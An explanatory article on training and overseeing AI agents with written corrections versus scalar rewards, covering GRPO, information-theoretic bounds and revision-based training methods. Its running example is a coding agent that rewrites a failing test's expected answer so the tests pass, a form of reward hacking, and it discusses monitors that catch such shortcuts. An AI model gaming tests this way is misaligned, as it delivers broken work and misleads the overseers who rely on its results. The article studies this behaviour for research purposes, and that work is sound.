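# Natural-language feedback versus scalar rewards for training and overseeing AI agents

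## Scores, written corrections and how each enters training

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, for example by calling tools or editing files, to complete a task. Developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks and, usually, scoring each attempt with 1 for success, 0 for failure, or a grade in between. Reinforcement learning methods use these scores to change the model so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. Because language models can read, developers can also give feedback in ordinary sentences that name a mistake and often suggest a remedy. Scores and written feedback differ in how much they can convey, which algorithms can use them, what they cost, and how easily a person can later check what the agent learned.

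Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a date parser, code that turns text such as "3 March 2026" into a date a program can use. One of the parser's tests fails. The agent changes the expected answer in the test file to match the parser's wrong output, then runs the tests again. They pass, so an automatic pass/fail check returns 1. Another language model reads the record of the agent's actions and writes, "You changed the test; restore it and fix the parser." *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding agents, uses a similar example, in which an agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing its code.

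### The parts of the training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, write it as a function π that takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible output y. One complete output, here the whole sequence of reading, editing and running tests, is an attempt, or rollout. The scalar reward, or score, is a number R(x, y) between 0 and 1 for that attempt. A feedback provider, which may be a person, a program or a model, takes the same prompt and attempt and returns written feedback. A developer can collect both a score and written feedback for the same attempt.

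For code, the number can come from a program that runs the tests. No such program exists for a summary or a conversation, so developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. They can also prompt a general language model, called a language-model judge, to read the attempt and grade it. The judge often writes its reasons before the grade. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that training typically discards the reasons and keeps the grade.

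A monitor is a model that reads an agent's attempts and returns a score, a correction or both. The term describes a role more than a technical design, and the same model can act as judge in training and as monitor afterwards. The monitor in the date-parser case returns a sentence, while the one in *hacktrace* returns only a score, from lightweight classifiers that rate how much partly written code looks like a shortcut.

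### Four scores and one update

A common way to train on scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops this network and instead estimates the expected reward by averaging the scores of several attempts the policy makes at the same prompt.

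Say the agent makes four attempts at the date parser. In one it edits the test and scores 1. In the other three it tries to repair the parser, fails, and scores 0. Subtracting the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score gives its advantage, a measure of how much better or worse than expected it did. The advantage is 0.75 for the test edit and −0.25 for each failed repair. Training then raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in the attempt that edited the test, including the harmless steps, and lowers the probability of every token in the three failed repairs. One of those repairs may have been one character away from a working parser, but it gets the same −0.25 as the others.

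The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, σ. If k of G attempts succeed, σ = √(k(G − k))/G. With one success in four attempts, σ is √3/4, or about 0.43, and the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division, arguing that it biases training. Without it, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when scores are 0 or 1, both versions push the policy from the average failed attempt towards the average successful one, with strength σ if the division is kept and σ² if it is dropped. Dividing therefore gives more relative weight to groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as happens on very easy or very hard tasks.

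If all four attempts score 0, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and there is no update. The same happens if all four score 1. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, all the attempts in a group of G get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of four, that is about 32 per cent at a success rate of one in four, and 81 per cent at one in twenty. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would have tied scores. These ties arise from comparing right-or-wrong marks within a group, and a finer-grained score would break many of them.

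A monitor's score can enter the same arithmetic. In *hacktrace*, it serves as a penalty within GRPO. The effect depends on the size of the penalty. In the date parser example, if the penalty lowers the test-editing attempt's reward from 1 to 0, all four rewards in the group are zero, so the policy stops learning to edit tests but also learns nothing about the parser. If the penalty lowers it to −1, the advantages are −0.75 for the edit and +0.25 for each of the three failed repairs, which moves the policy away from the edit and towards those repairs. The calculation has no way to include the instruction "restore it and fix the parser".

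### Where a written correction can go

The simplest way to use a written correction is to add it to the agent's context, the text the model processes while it works. Someone appends the monitor's sentence to the conversation, and the agent restores the test and tries again. This doesn't change the agent's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, so the agent may edit another test in a new session. Training the agent to follow corrections doesn't fix this by itself. When Song and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning over conversations of attempt, feedback and revision, the revisions improved but the first attempts hardly did.

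A developer can make the effect of a correction last by training it into the model's weights. One way is to have the model revise its attempt using the correction, then train it to produce the revised version from the original prompt alone. The correction is then privileged information, available during training but not when the model is in use. Luo and colleagues instead give the model a comment both in training and in use. Their model learns which outputs go with which comments, and a user then supplies the comment they want the output to receive, such as praise for correct and efficient code.

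A lesson can also be stored in a prompt rather than in the weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, distinguish weight-based knowledge, held in billions of opaque parameters, from prompt-based knowledge, held in text that the model reads before each task. Their method uses a second language model to rewrite the agent's standing instructions after looking at a batch of attempts, and keeps a rewrite if the average reward goes up. For the coding agent, the stored lesson might be "Never edit a test to make it pass."

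Finally, text can help to produce a score. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), a person comments on a caption, for instance to say that it names the wrong animal. A separate network uses the comment to label each phrase of a newly generated caption as correct, wrong or not relevant, and the labels become extra reward. The captioning model never receives the comment itself. A coding version might use the monitor's remarks to train a scorer that marks down edits to test files, but the policy would still learn from a number.

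### Better training and better oversight

Discussions of written feedback often merge two questions: which signal produces a more capable agent for the same effort, and which lets people see and, if necessary, undo what the agent has learned. The answer to one may not answer the other. Suppose a developer updates the agent's weights by training it on an attempt revised to follow the date-parser correction. The agent may well improve, and the developer has a readable record of what it was taught, but it is harder to establish what the agent learned. It may have learned to leave tests alone, or to leave them alone only when something is likely to check.

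In most of Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, the model that rewrote the instructions saw attempts and numerical rewards but no written feedback. It still produced lessons as text that a person could read and edit, often including a plain description of the exploit it recommended. The lessons were readable because the method stored them in the instructions, regardless of the form of the signal.

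Some methods aim to help with both training and oversight. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) trains a model that identifies desirable behaviour for an agent to imitate and can also explain its choices, so that people can verify the imitation data. The paper reports improvements on three instruction-following benchmarks, but these are evidence only about training, because they don't depend on whether people can understand the explanations.

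### How the two signals developed

The case for a single number has a theoretical statement. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis: that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of one received number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Those preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of rational choice:

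- any two options are comparable (indifference counts as a comparison);
- preferences do not run in circles;
- mixing both options with the same third outcome, at the same odds, does not reverse a preference;
- for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Under a fifth axiom, about time, putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a discount factor that depends only on that event. Preferences can be matched by a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience if and only if they meet all five axioms.

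*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions and argues for relaxing it. But someone can accept the hypothesis in full and still prefer written corrections. It concerns whether a number can rank behaviours and doesn't address how quickly a learner can find the good ones from numbers alone.

In practice, the reward was hard to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They fitted a reward model so that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 was exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. They then trained the policy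 to maximize the predicted reward. People gave feedback on under 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from that paper through work on fine-tuning and summarization to the instruction-following models of 2022.

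Interest in written feedback grew out of a complaint that each of those comparisons conveys little. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 machine-written summaries and had a model produce 20 revisions of each. They picked the revision most similar to the comment and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. Human evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 51 per cent of the time (plus or minus 5 points), against 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The result is encouraging for 100 comments, but it does not show that comments work better than comparisons, because no model in the experiment learned from comparisons collected with the same human effort.

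The same paper suggests why the idea took off when it did. Written feedback is of little use to a model that cannot follow it, and on a toy task of removing specified words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model followed the feedback 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for the next largest. In late 2023, *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) presented learning from language feedback as a generalization of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent is told to maximize its accumulated reward and each comment reads "You've received a reward of X". The benchmark separates feedback into assessments of current performance, explanations of past behaviour and suggestions for what to do next. The date-parser correction has an explanation before its semicolon and a suggestion after it.

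### Between a bare number and free text

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys current methods and sorts them by when they use language. Before the agent starts, text can define the task. For example, an issue report states the goal, and in some systems a language model writes the reward function as code. While the agent works, text can steer it without changing its weights, through self-critique, error messages, debate between models or notes from earlier episodes. In training, text is used to change the weights. The survey's example is a coding agent that uses error messages to revise a patch and whose successes and failures later become training data.

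Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much they compress the language, from full critiques to comparisons reduced to a single number. They count RLHF as the most compressed form of verbal feedback, whereas Luo and colleagues treat it as the practice that written feedback should replace. This disagreement is mostly about labels, but it can mislead. Tayal and colleagues list InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, among the headline successes of verbal feedback, yet the human feedback used to train its reward model consisted of rankings, with no written corrections. They also acknowledge that no theory yet establishes when verbal feedback makes learning more efficient.

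Most methods in use fall somewhere between the extremes. The test-editing attempt might receive any of these:

| Signal | What the attempt might receive |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail score | 1 |
| Step scores | Reading the error: 1. Editing the test: 0. Running the tests: 1. |
| Rubric score | Tests unchanged: 0 of 2. Parser repaired: 0 of 2. Code runs: 1 of 1. Total: 0.2. |
| Text with a score | 0, and "You changed the test; restore it and fix the parser." |
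| Text alone | "You changed the test; restore it and fix the parser." |

Step scores identify the faulty step, but less precisely once they are used in training. In the step-scored version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If an agent reads an error message correctly and then makes a bad edit, the edit's low score also lowers the advantage of the tokens in the reading step. A rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, keeps different faults separate until the points are added into a single score.

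Some methods described as learning from language also use scores. Song and colleagues use the comment to get a better second attempt and the reward to decide how strongly to learn from that attempt. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) asks a language model whether a revision incorporates the feedback and uses the yes-or-no answer to score revisions. Luo and colleagues go furthest in doing without a score. They train their model directly on pairs of outputs and comments, and in pilot experiments it matched or surpassed GRPO.

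## What a correction can tell an agent that a score cannot

Luo and colleagues list loss of information as their first objection to scalar rewards. Information theory can quantify this loss, but the amount lost isn't enough to determine which signal trains agents better.

### How much a pass or fail conveys

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If attempts pass with probability p, finding out whether one passed conveys on average

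H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The essay *bits per sample* uses this formula to explain why pass/fail training is slow when a model rarely succeeds. Each result carries an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. At a 1 per cent pass rate, a success carries 6.6 bits, but about 99 in 100 attempts fail, and those failures carry little information because they were nearly certain.

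On long tasks, a score provides little information per token generated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers training OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, on tasks it completes half the time. It estimates that each attempt would take more than a million output tokens, which gives less than one bit of information per million tokens.

If pass/fail training delivers as few bits as this arithmetic implies, a small set of added weights should be able to hold everything learned. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tests this using LoRA, which trains only such an add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. With about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, training delivered at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, matched full training. The result fits the argument, but 3 million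 parameters can hold far more than 320,000 bits, so the experiment couldn't distinguish one bit per attempt from several.

### A ceiling on scores

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, a method that trains with step-by-step critiques, turn the argument into a bound. Let R be the reward and Z the guidance that an ideal teacher would give about the steps of a solution. The mutual information I(R;Z) is the number of bits that R reveals about Z, and

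I(R;Z) ≤ H(R),

where H(R) is the entropy of the reward, the average information in learning its value. For a pass/fail reward it is at most one bit. Their example has two wrong steps towards solving 2x + 5 = 13. One moves the 5 across with the wrong sign, giving 2x = 13 + 5, and the other jumps straight to x = 3. Both receive 0.2, while a written comment can name each fault.

The same bound holds for any signal, including a comment T, for which I(T;Z) ≤ H(T). H(T) is large because comments can take a huge number of forms, but a given comment can carry far less information about Z than the bound allows. Random words, for example, have very high entropy and carry no information about Z. The bound therefore limits how much information a score can carry, but it doesn't show that text is useful.

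When a judge writes a critique and derives the grade from it, the critique contains at least as much information about Z as the grade does. This isn't necessarily true of scores from another source, since a test suite can catch a bug that the critique misses.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a chain of reasoning has many dimensions, while a number has only one. Taken literally, this proves little, because a number with enough digits can encode a whole paragraph. In practice, though, a score is limited by how training uses it. In GRPO, a score of 0.3 instead of 0.2 can only mean "slightly better".

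### Guessing a four-digit code

Suppose an agent has to find a hidden four-digit code and all 10,000 codes are equally likely. The number of guesses it needs depends on the feedback it gets after each wrong guess.

| Reply to a wrong guess | Most guesses needed | Average | Bits in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 10,000 | about 5,000 | 0.0015 |
| The first wrong position | 37 | 19 | 0.52 |
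| Right or wrong for each position | 10 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| The first wrong position and its correct digit | 5 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| The whole code | 2 | 2 | 13.3 |

A bare "wrong" rules out only one four-digit code. If the reply also gives the first wrong position, the agent knows that every earlier digit is right and can rule out one digit at that position. Each of the four positions has nine wrong digits, so the agent fails at most 36 times and succeeds by the 37th guess. If the reply gives the correct digit too, each failure fixes one position, so the agent succeeds by the fifth guess. For an eight-digit code, the agent needs about 50 million guesses on average with pass/fail feedback alone, at most 73 if it is told the first wrong position, and at most 9 if it is also told the correct digit.

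Naming the first wrong position gives half a bit of information on the first guess, less than a coin toss but about 350 times as much as "wrong". The step scores in the third row, four marks of 0 or 1, give more information than the verbal hint above them. But they don't supply the replacement digit, because a score only rates something the agent did, while a suggestion can name something it has not yet tried.

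The puzzle exaggerates the advantage of a correction for a trained language model, which doesn't guess uniformly. An agent that already repairs the date parser one time in four needs, on average, four independent attempts to succeed.

### The formal theory

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the puzzle. The agent chooses an action and reads a comment on it, but never sees the reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses. Each is a text description of the task, complete enough to determine the reward and the feedback for every action. In the puzzle, each possible code is a hypothesis.

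The agent also has a verifier, a function that measures how badly a hypothesis contradicts a comment on a given action and returns a loss between 0 and 1. After the comment "the second digit should be 7", every code with a different second digit gets a positive loss. A loss of zero means only that nothing has contradicted the hypothesis so far.

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty with the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action could still reveal something new about the reward. An action meets this condition if two hypotheses both fit all the earlier feedback but disagree about that action's reward by more than a small tolerance. The ordinary eluder dimension is similar, except that the hypotheses must agree on earlier rewards instead of fitting earlier feedback. For a solution of L steps with S options at each, the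 transfer eluder dimension is at most of order Sᴸ when the feedback is pass/fail, SL when it identifies the first error, L when it also corrects that error, and constant when it shows the whole solution. Setting S = 10 and L = 4 gives the pattern in the table.

Their central comparison concerns feedback they call discriminative. If two hypotheses assign different rewards to an action, the verifier must be able to tell them apart from the comment on that action. Formally, there is a constant C such that

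|r(a) − r′(a)|² ≤ C × (expected excess loss of the wrong hypothesis),

where r(a) and r′(a) are the rewards under the true and the wrong hypothesis, and the excess is measured from the lowest achievable expected loss. For such feedback they prove that the transfer eluder dimension, with the loss multiplied by C, is no larger than the eluder dimension for learning from rewards. A comment that includes the verdict qualifies if the verifier can extract it. Praise for tidy variable names, with no hint of whether the code works, does not.

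The proposition compares two measures of difficulty, which is narrower than proving that comments speed up learning. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, has its own guarantee. Its regret, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action, grows with the number of rounds T at a rate of up to T^(3/4), compared with √T for standard methods that see rewards. HELiX matches √T when the verifier's loss has a suitable form, such as squared error. A large dimension also doesn't always mean a hard problem. If the feedback names the best action, the dimension can be infinite and the agent still finishes in one step.

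The theory covers learning within a model's context, with no change to its weights. In experiments on Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting. Both methods received language feedback, so the result is not a comparison between text and scores.

### Reading the feedback correctly

The guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, that the agent can work out rewards from a hypothesis, and that it has a verifier to interpret comments. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average no false hypothesis fits the comments better than the true one. Occasional misreadings are tolerable if they cancel out, but a systematic error of size Δ adds a loss per round of order √Δ. An error of 0.01 could therefore add roughly 0.1 to the loss in every round, up to a constant factor, however long the agent learns.

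Small models can be very bad at interpreting corrections. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six small models it tested became more likely to repeat a failed tool call after the call and its error message appeared in the transcript. Their most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, which makes copying more likely. On a separate code-repair task, the error message itself made models slightly less likely to reproduce the faulty program.

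Other misreadings are subtler. In one case in *Seq@K* (2026), a benchmark of repeated revision, the feedback was that the agent should have declined an off-topic question instead of answering it. The agent kept answering, changing only which painting side job it recommended, and failed the same criterion five times. Other revisions addressed every request but broke something that had previously passed. Tayal and colleagues describe a related problem in which a tool returns an accurate error message but the model misidentifies the cause.

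The content of a comment can make a large difference. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had finished reinforcement learning and still failed all four attempts at 29 per cent of its training questions. The model revised its answers to these questions after receiving one of three comments. When told only that its solution was incorrect, it solved 7.05 per cent of them. Adding the correct final answer didn't help, with 6.88 per cent solved. With a step-by-step critique, it solved 55.37 per cent, although only about 60 per cent of the critiques were valid. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help where verdicts don't. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of explanation, because a rule produced the two short comments, while another model wrote the critiques and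 may have added information of its own.

### When the feedback is wrong

In the code puzzle, falsely calling a guess wrong rules out at most one code, while falsely saying "the first digit should be 7" rules out 9,000, including the right one. An agent that trusts each comment completely can never recover from such an error, so HELiX keeps hypotheses whose average loss is close to the best instead of discarding them at the first contradiction.

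*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which describes a method for matching users with language models, gives a more reassuring bound on regret. Each round of language feedback has a value κ, positive if the feedback is informative and negative if it is misleading. The bound falls by the sum of these values, so one misleading comment raises it by a limited amount. But the harm accumulates if a monitor misleads by the same margin every round.

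### Finer scores and irrelevant words

Much of the case against scores applies specifically to giving one pass/fail mark per attempt. In an exchange collected in *sft v rl* (2025), the researcher Susan Zhang argues that when reinforcement learning uses rewards for intermediate steps or tokens, the information per attempt can grow with the attempt's length.

A finer grading scale conveys less information than its range suggests if the judge is inconsistent. A grade from 0 to 100 could convey up to 6.7 bits. In the creative-writing experiment of *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), repeated grades of the same story by Claude Opus 4.1 had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the stories' true quality had a standard deviation of 10 points, and both quality and grading errors were normally distributed, each grade would convey only about 1.3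 bits. The judge's comments may be just as inconsistent, but their inconsistency is harder to measure.

More informative feedback also does not always make learning much easier. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from one total score per attempt is statistically no harder than learning from a score per step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The result depends on coverage, meaning how well the collected attempts represent the steps a good policy would take. In the four-digit code puzzle, coverage is good if the total counts correct digits, because random guessing gets each digit right one time in ten. If only the complete code scores, a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries, and the guarantee becomes very weak.

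Polynomial factors can still greatly increase the number of examples needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows that step scores reduce this number by a factor that grows as n/ln n for n steps, provided the steps are not redundant. That is about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100.

The opposite objection is that much of the information in text has nothing to do with the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, while training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. It attributes this to the outcome bit being entirely about success, while most token-level information concerns incidental wording. The essay is explicitly speculative and is about pretraining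 and imitation, but the same concern applies to critiques. If a monitor could phrase the date-parser correction in 1,000 equally likely ways with the same meaning, the choice of wording adds about 10 bits of entropy but teaches the agent nothing more about the parser.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment that swaps a score for a comment usually changes other things too.

| What else may change | How it can mislead | A suitable control |
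|---|---|---|
| The feedback's author | A stronger model adds knowledge in any format | Have one model produce both signals |
| Access to the answer | A comment can leak the solution | Give the author the same reference material for both |
| Frequency and detail | Step comments compete with one final score | Compare step comments with step scores |
| Extra attempts | Some retries succeed by luck | Allow the same retries, from the same points, after a bare "wrong" |
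| Computing effort | Writing and reading comments costs tokens | Match total processor time |
| Tuning and starting model | One method gets better settings, or a model that already knows the material | Tune both methods and repeat with another model family |
| Help at test time | One agent sees feedback during the test | Test first attempts without feedback |

The source of the feedback is often the hardest factor to control when comparing corrections with scores. In the creative-writing experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 supervised Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, so an improvement could reflect the supervisor's knowledge as much as the form of its feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) avoided this problem when comparing two kinds of score. The same large model supplied either marks for each step or a verdict on the whole solution, and small reward models trained on the step marks were better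 at picking correct solutions. The paper also tested a simple check of the final answer, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and left readers to judge whether this check or the whole-solution verdict was the fairer baseline.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) plants an error in a response and generates three short replies to it. One gives the fix, one identifies the problem without solving it, and one just says "Wrong." This design is useful for studying the content of a comment because the error stays the same while the detail changes.

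Computing effort and tuning are easier to control. When STRIDE compared its method with one that turns critiques into step scores, it used verifiers of nearly equal accuracy and the same processor time for both. It also tested restarts from earlier steps without the critiques, and the restarts alone helped. Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates for every condition. It used a Llama model for its main mathematics experiments because the Qwen models' pretraining had included data that improves their mathematics.

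## Training on answers revised after feedback

A developer can use revised answers to train a correction into an agent's weights. The agent attempts a task, a monitor corrects it in writing, and the agent revises its attempt after reading the correction. The developer then trains the agent to produce the revision from the original request alone. In the date-parser case, the agent edits the test, reads the monitor's correction, and submits a working parser with the test intact. Training makes the agent more likely to submit that revised work when it sees only the request to fix the parser.

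Versions of this procedure differ mainly in which revisions they train on and how much weight they give each one. Nearly all use a score to make these choices.

### Imitation learning from Language Feedback

Scheurer and colleagues' 100-comment summarization experiment was an early version of this method. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) generalized it into an algorithm called Imitation learning from Language Feedback and tried it on programming. They used MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks with three unit tests each, and CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters.

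For 321 of the tasks, none of the model's 30 programs passed. People chose one failed program per task, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and wrote a repaired version. Chen and colleagues trained a copy of CodeGen-Mono on 44 of these examples to revise programs. Given human comments on programs for 128 other tasks, this copy produced passing revisions for 78. They then trained the original model on those 78 programs, with only the task description as input, and tested it on 100 separate tasks.

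| Extra training data | Chance that a single program passes |
|---|---|
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% |
| None | 26% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% |
| Model revisions guided by human comments | 36% |

The headline improvement, from 22 to 36 per cent, is the difference between two trained models. The gain over the untrained model is smaller, at 10 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on MBPP's solutions worked poorly because many of them were unlike anything CodeGen-Mono would write, so learning them required larger changes to its weights. Revisions of the model's own programs were closer to what it already produced.

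The comments affected the revisions. When the researchers gave the model comments written for other programs, the chance that at least one of ten revisions passed fell from 13.8 to 4.0 per cent. But none of the models in the table learned from rewards, so the experiment can't show whether comments work better than scores. The method also relied heavily on unit tests, both to select the programs that needed comments and to exclude failed revisions from the final training.

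### Why practice at revising may not improve first attempts

A more obvious approach is to run reinforcement learning on the whole conversation. Let x₀ be the request, y₀ the first attempt, x₁ the conversation after someone has added the attempt and the correction, and y₁ the revision. Multi-turn training maximizes the expected value of

R(x₀, y₀) + R(x₀, y₁).

When a revision succeeds, the update raises π(y₁ | x₁), the probability of that revision when the agent sees the correction, but doesn't directly raise π(y₁ | x₀), the probability of the same output when the agent sees only the request. The agent can therefore earn more reward by getting better at using corrections, without much change in its first attempts. It could also ignore the corrections. Song and colleagues point out that the objective would still make sense if meaningless tokens replaced the feedback.

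Their results mostly fit this account. On Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some speakers always tell the truth and the others always lie, multi-turn GRPO solved 63.6 per cent of test puzzles after feedback but only 35.2 per cent on the first attempt, slightly below the 37.3 per cent for ordinary single-attempt GRPO. Shortest Path, a maze task, shows the same pattern. But on Binary Matrix, a grid puzzle, multi-turn training raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for single-attempt training. Practice at revising can evidently improve first attempts, but it doesn't do so reliably.

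### Making the revision teach the first attempt

Song and colleagues' first method, self-distillation, trains the policy to produce good revisions without the correction. It maximizes the expected value of

[π(y₁ | x₀) / π_ref(y₁ | x₁)] × A(x₀, y₁),

where A is the advantage of the revision and π_ref is a reference probability that the developer can choose. The revisions come from the policy with the correction in view.

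One choice for π_ref is π(y₁ | x₁), the probability that the policy produces the revision after seeing the correction. The fraction is then an importance weight that adjusts for this extra information. A revision that was twice as likely with the correction as without it gets a weight of one half. If A is the reward, the weighted average equals the expected reward of a first attempt, which the developer wants to increase.

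The advantage also needs a baseline, an amount to subtract from each reward. Standard GRPO practice would be to subtract the average reward of the revisions. But good corrections make most revisions succeed, and a group with tied scores gives no update. With a success rate of 95 per cent and groups of eight, the probability of a tie is

0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸ ≈ 0.66.

About 66 per cent of groups would therefore provide no training signal for the first attempt, rising to 92 per cent at a success rate of 99 per cent. Once the success rate exceeds one half, better feedback reduces the number of useful groups.

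Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts at the date parser pass, and all eight revisions do. Subtracting the revisions' average would give every revision an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, while subtracting the first attempts' average gives each one 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A failed revision would get −0.25. The training signal now fades only when the first attempts become reliable. Song and colleagues also consider subtracting the reward of the attempt that each revision replaced, but a correct revision of an already correct attempt would then give the policy no training signal, and a single reward is usually a noisier baseline than an average of eight.

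The importance weights are also very uneven, because a revision's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens and small differences compound. On AIME24, a 30-problem competition exam, the log ratio between the two probabilities averaged 0.13 per token but 142 for a whole revision, which corresponds to a ratio of about 10⁶². An average with such weights depends almost entirely on a few rare revisions. Clipping the ratios to a narrow range reduces this effect, but training was still unstable.

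The final method drops the weights. Setting π_ref to the current value of π(y₁ | x₀) leaves the update

A(x₀, y₁) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀),

where ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) is the change in weights that most increases the log probability of the revision. This amounts to imitating the revisions in proportion to their advantages. It is biased, because it no longer follows the exact gradient of first-attempt reward, but in tests on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, it beat the clipped versions.

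Imitation learning from Language Feedback fits the same formula, with an advantage of 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a failed one. Song and colleagues tested this rule and found that it did worse than self-distillation, which can also push the policy away from failed revisions. They added self-distillation to reinforcement learning, so the policy still received ordinary reward-based updates for both attempts.

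### Predicting the critique

The second method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique, token by token, from the request and the attempt. For example, given the record of its work on the date parser, the agent would learn to produce "You changed the test; restore it and fix the parser." The training objective is the multi-turn reward minus a multiple of the prediction loss, −log π(c | x, y), where x is the request, y is the attempt and c is the critique.

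Song and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why learning to write criticism could improve the work being criticized. It starts from how little information rewards provide when few attempts pass. Suppose a fraction ε of attempts pass. In the simplest reward-based update, which has no baseline, a failed attempt contributes zero. So for any direction in which the weights could move, the average contribution and the mean square contribution are each ε times their values among successes. The ratio of the average to the root mean square is therefore at most √ε. The number of attempts needed to tell whether to move forwards or backwards in that direction grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so it is at least of order 1/ε.

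The untrained learner solved 5.8 per cent of Knights and Knaves puzzles and 0.1 per cent of Binary Matrix puzzles, so the bound is on the order of 17 attempts for the first task and 1,000 for the second, ignoring constant factors. A critique, by contrast, gives the policy text to predict after every failure.

More attempts may not be enough, because the successful ones can carry information about only a few directions in the model's internal representation. Early in training, reward alone hardly changes the representation in the other directions. Song and colleagues prove that training the model to predict critiques does, if the critiques are varied enough and the model's initial predictions are systematically wrong. The proof uses a simplified policy and assumes that attempts continue to be sampled from the untrained model. It doesn't show that these changes improve the model, and it doesn't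 rule out the same effect from critiques that have a distinctive style but no useful content.

### What the experiments found

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct wrote the feedback, in critiques of up to 200 words that each ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The table gives results for first attempts, with no feedback at test time. LitBench, a story-writing test, is scored from 1 to 10, and the other rows show the fraction of answers that were correct. DAPO and DeepMath are training sets.

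| Test | GRPO, single attempt | GRPO, multi-turn | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
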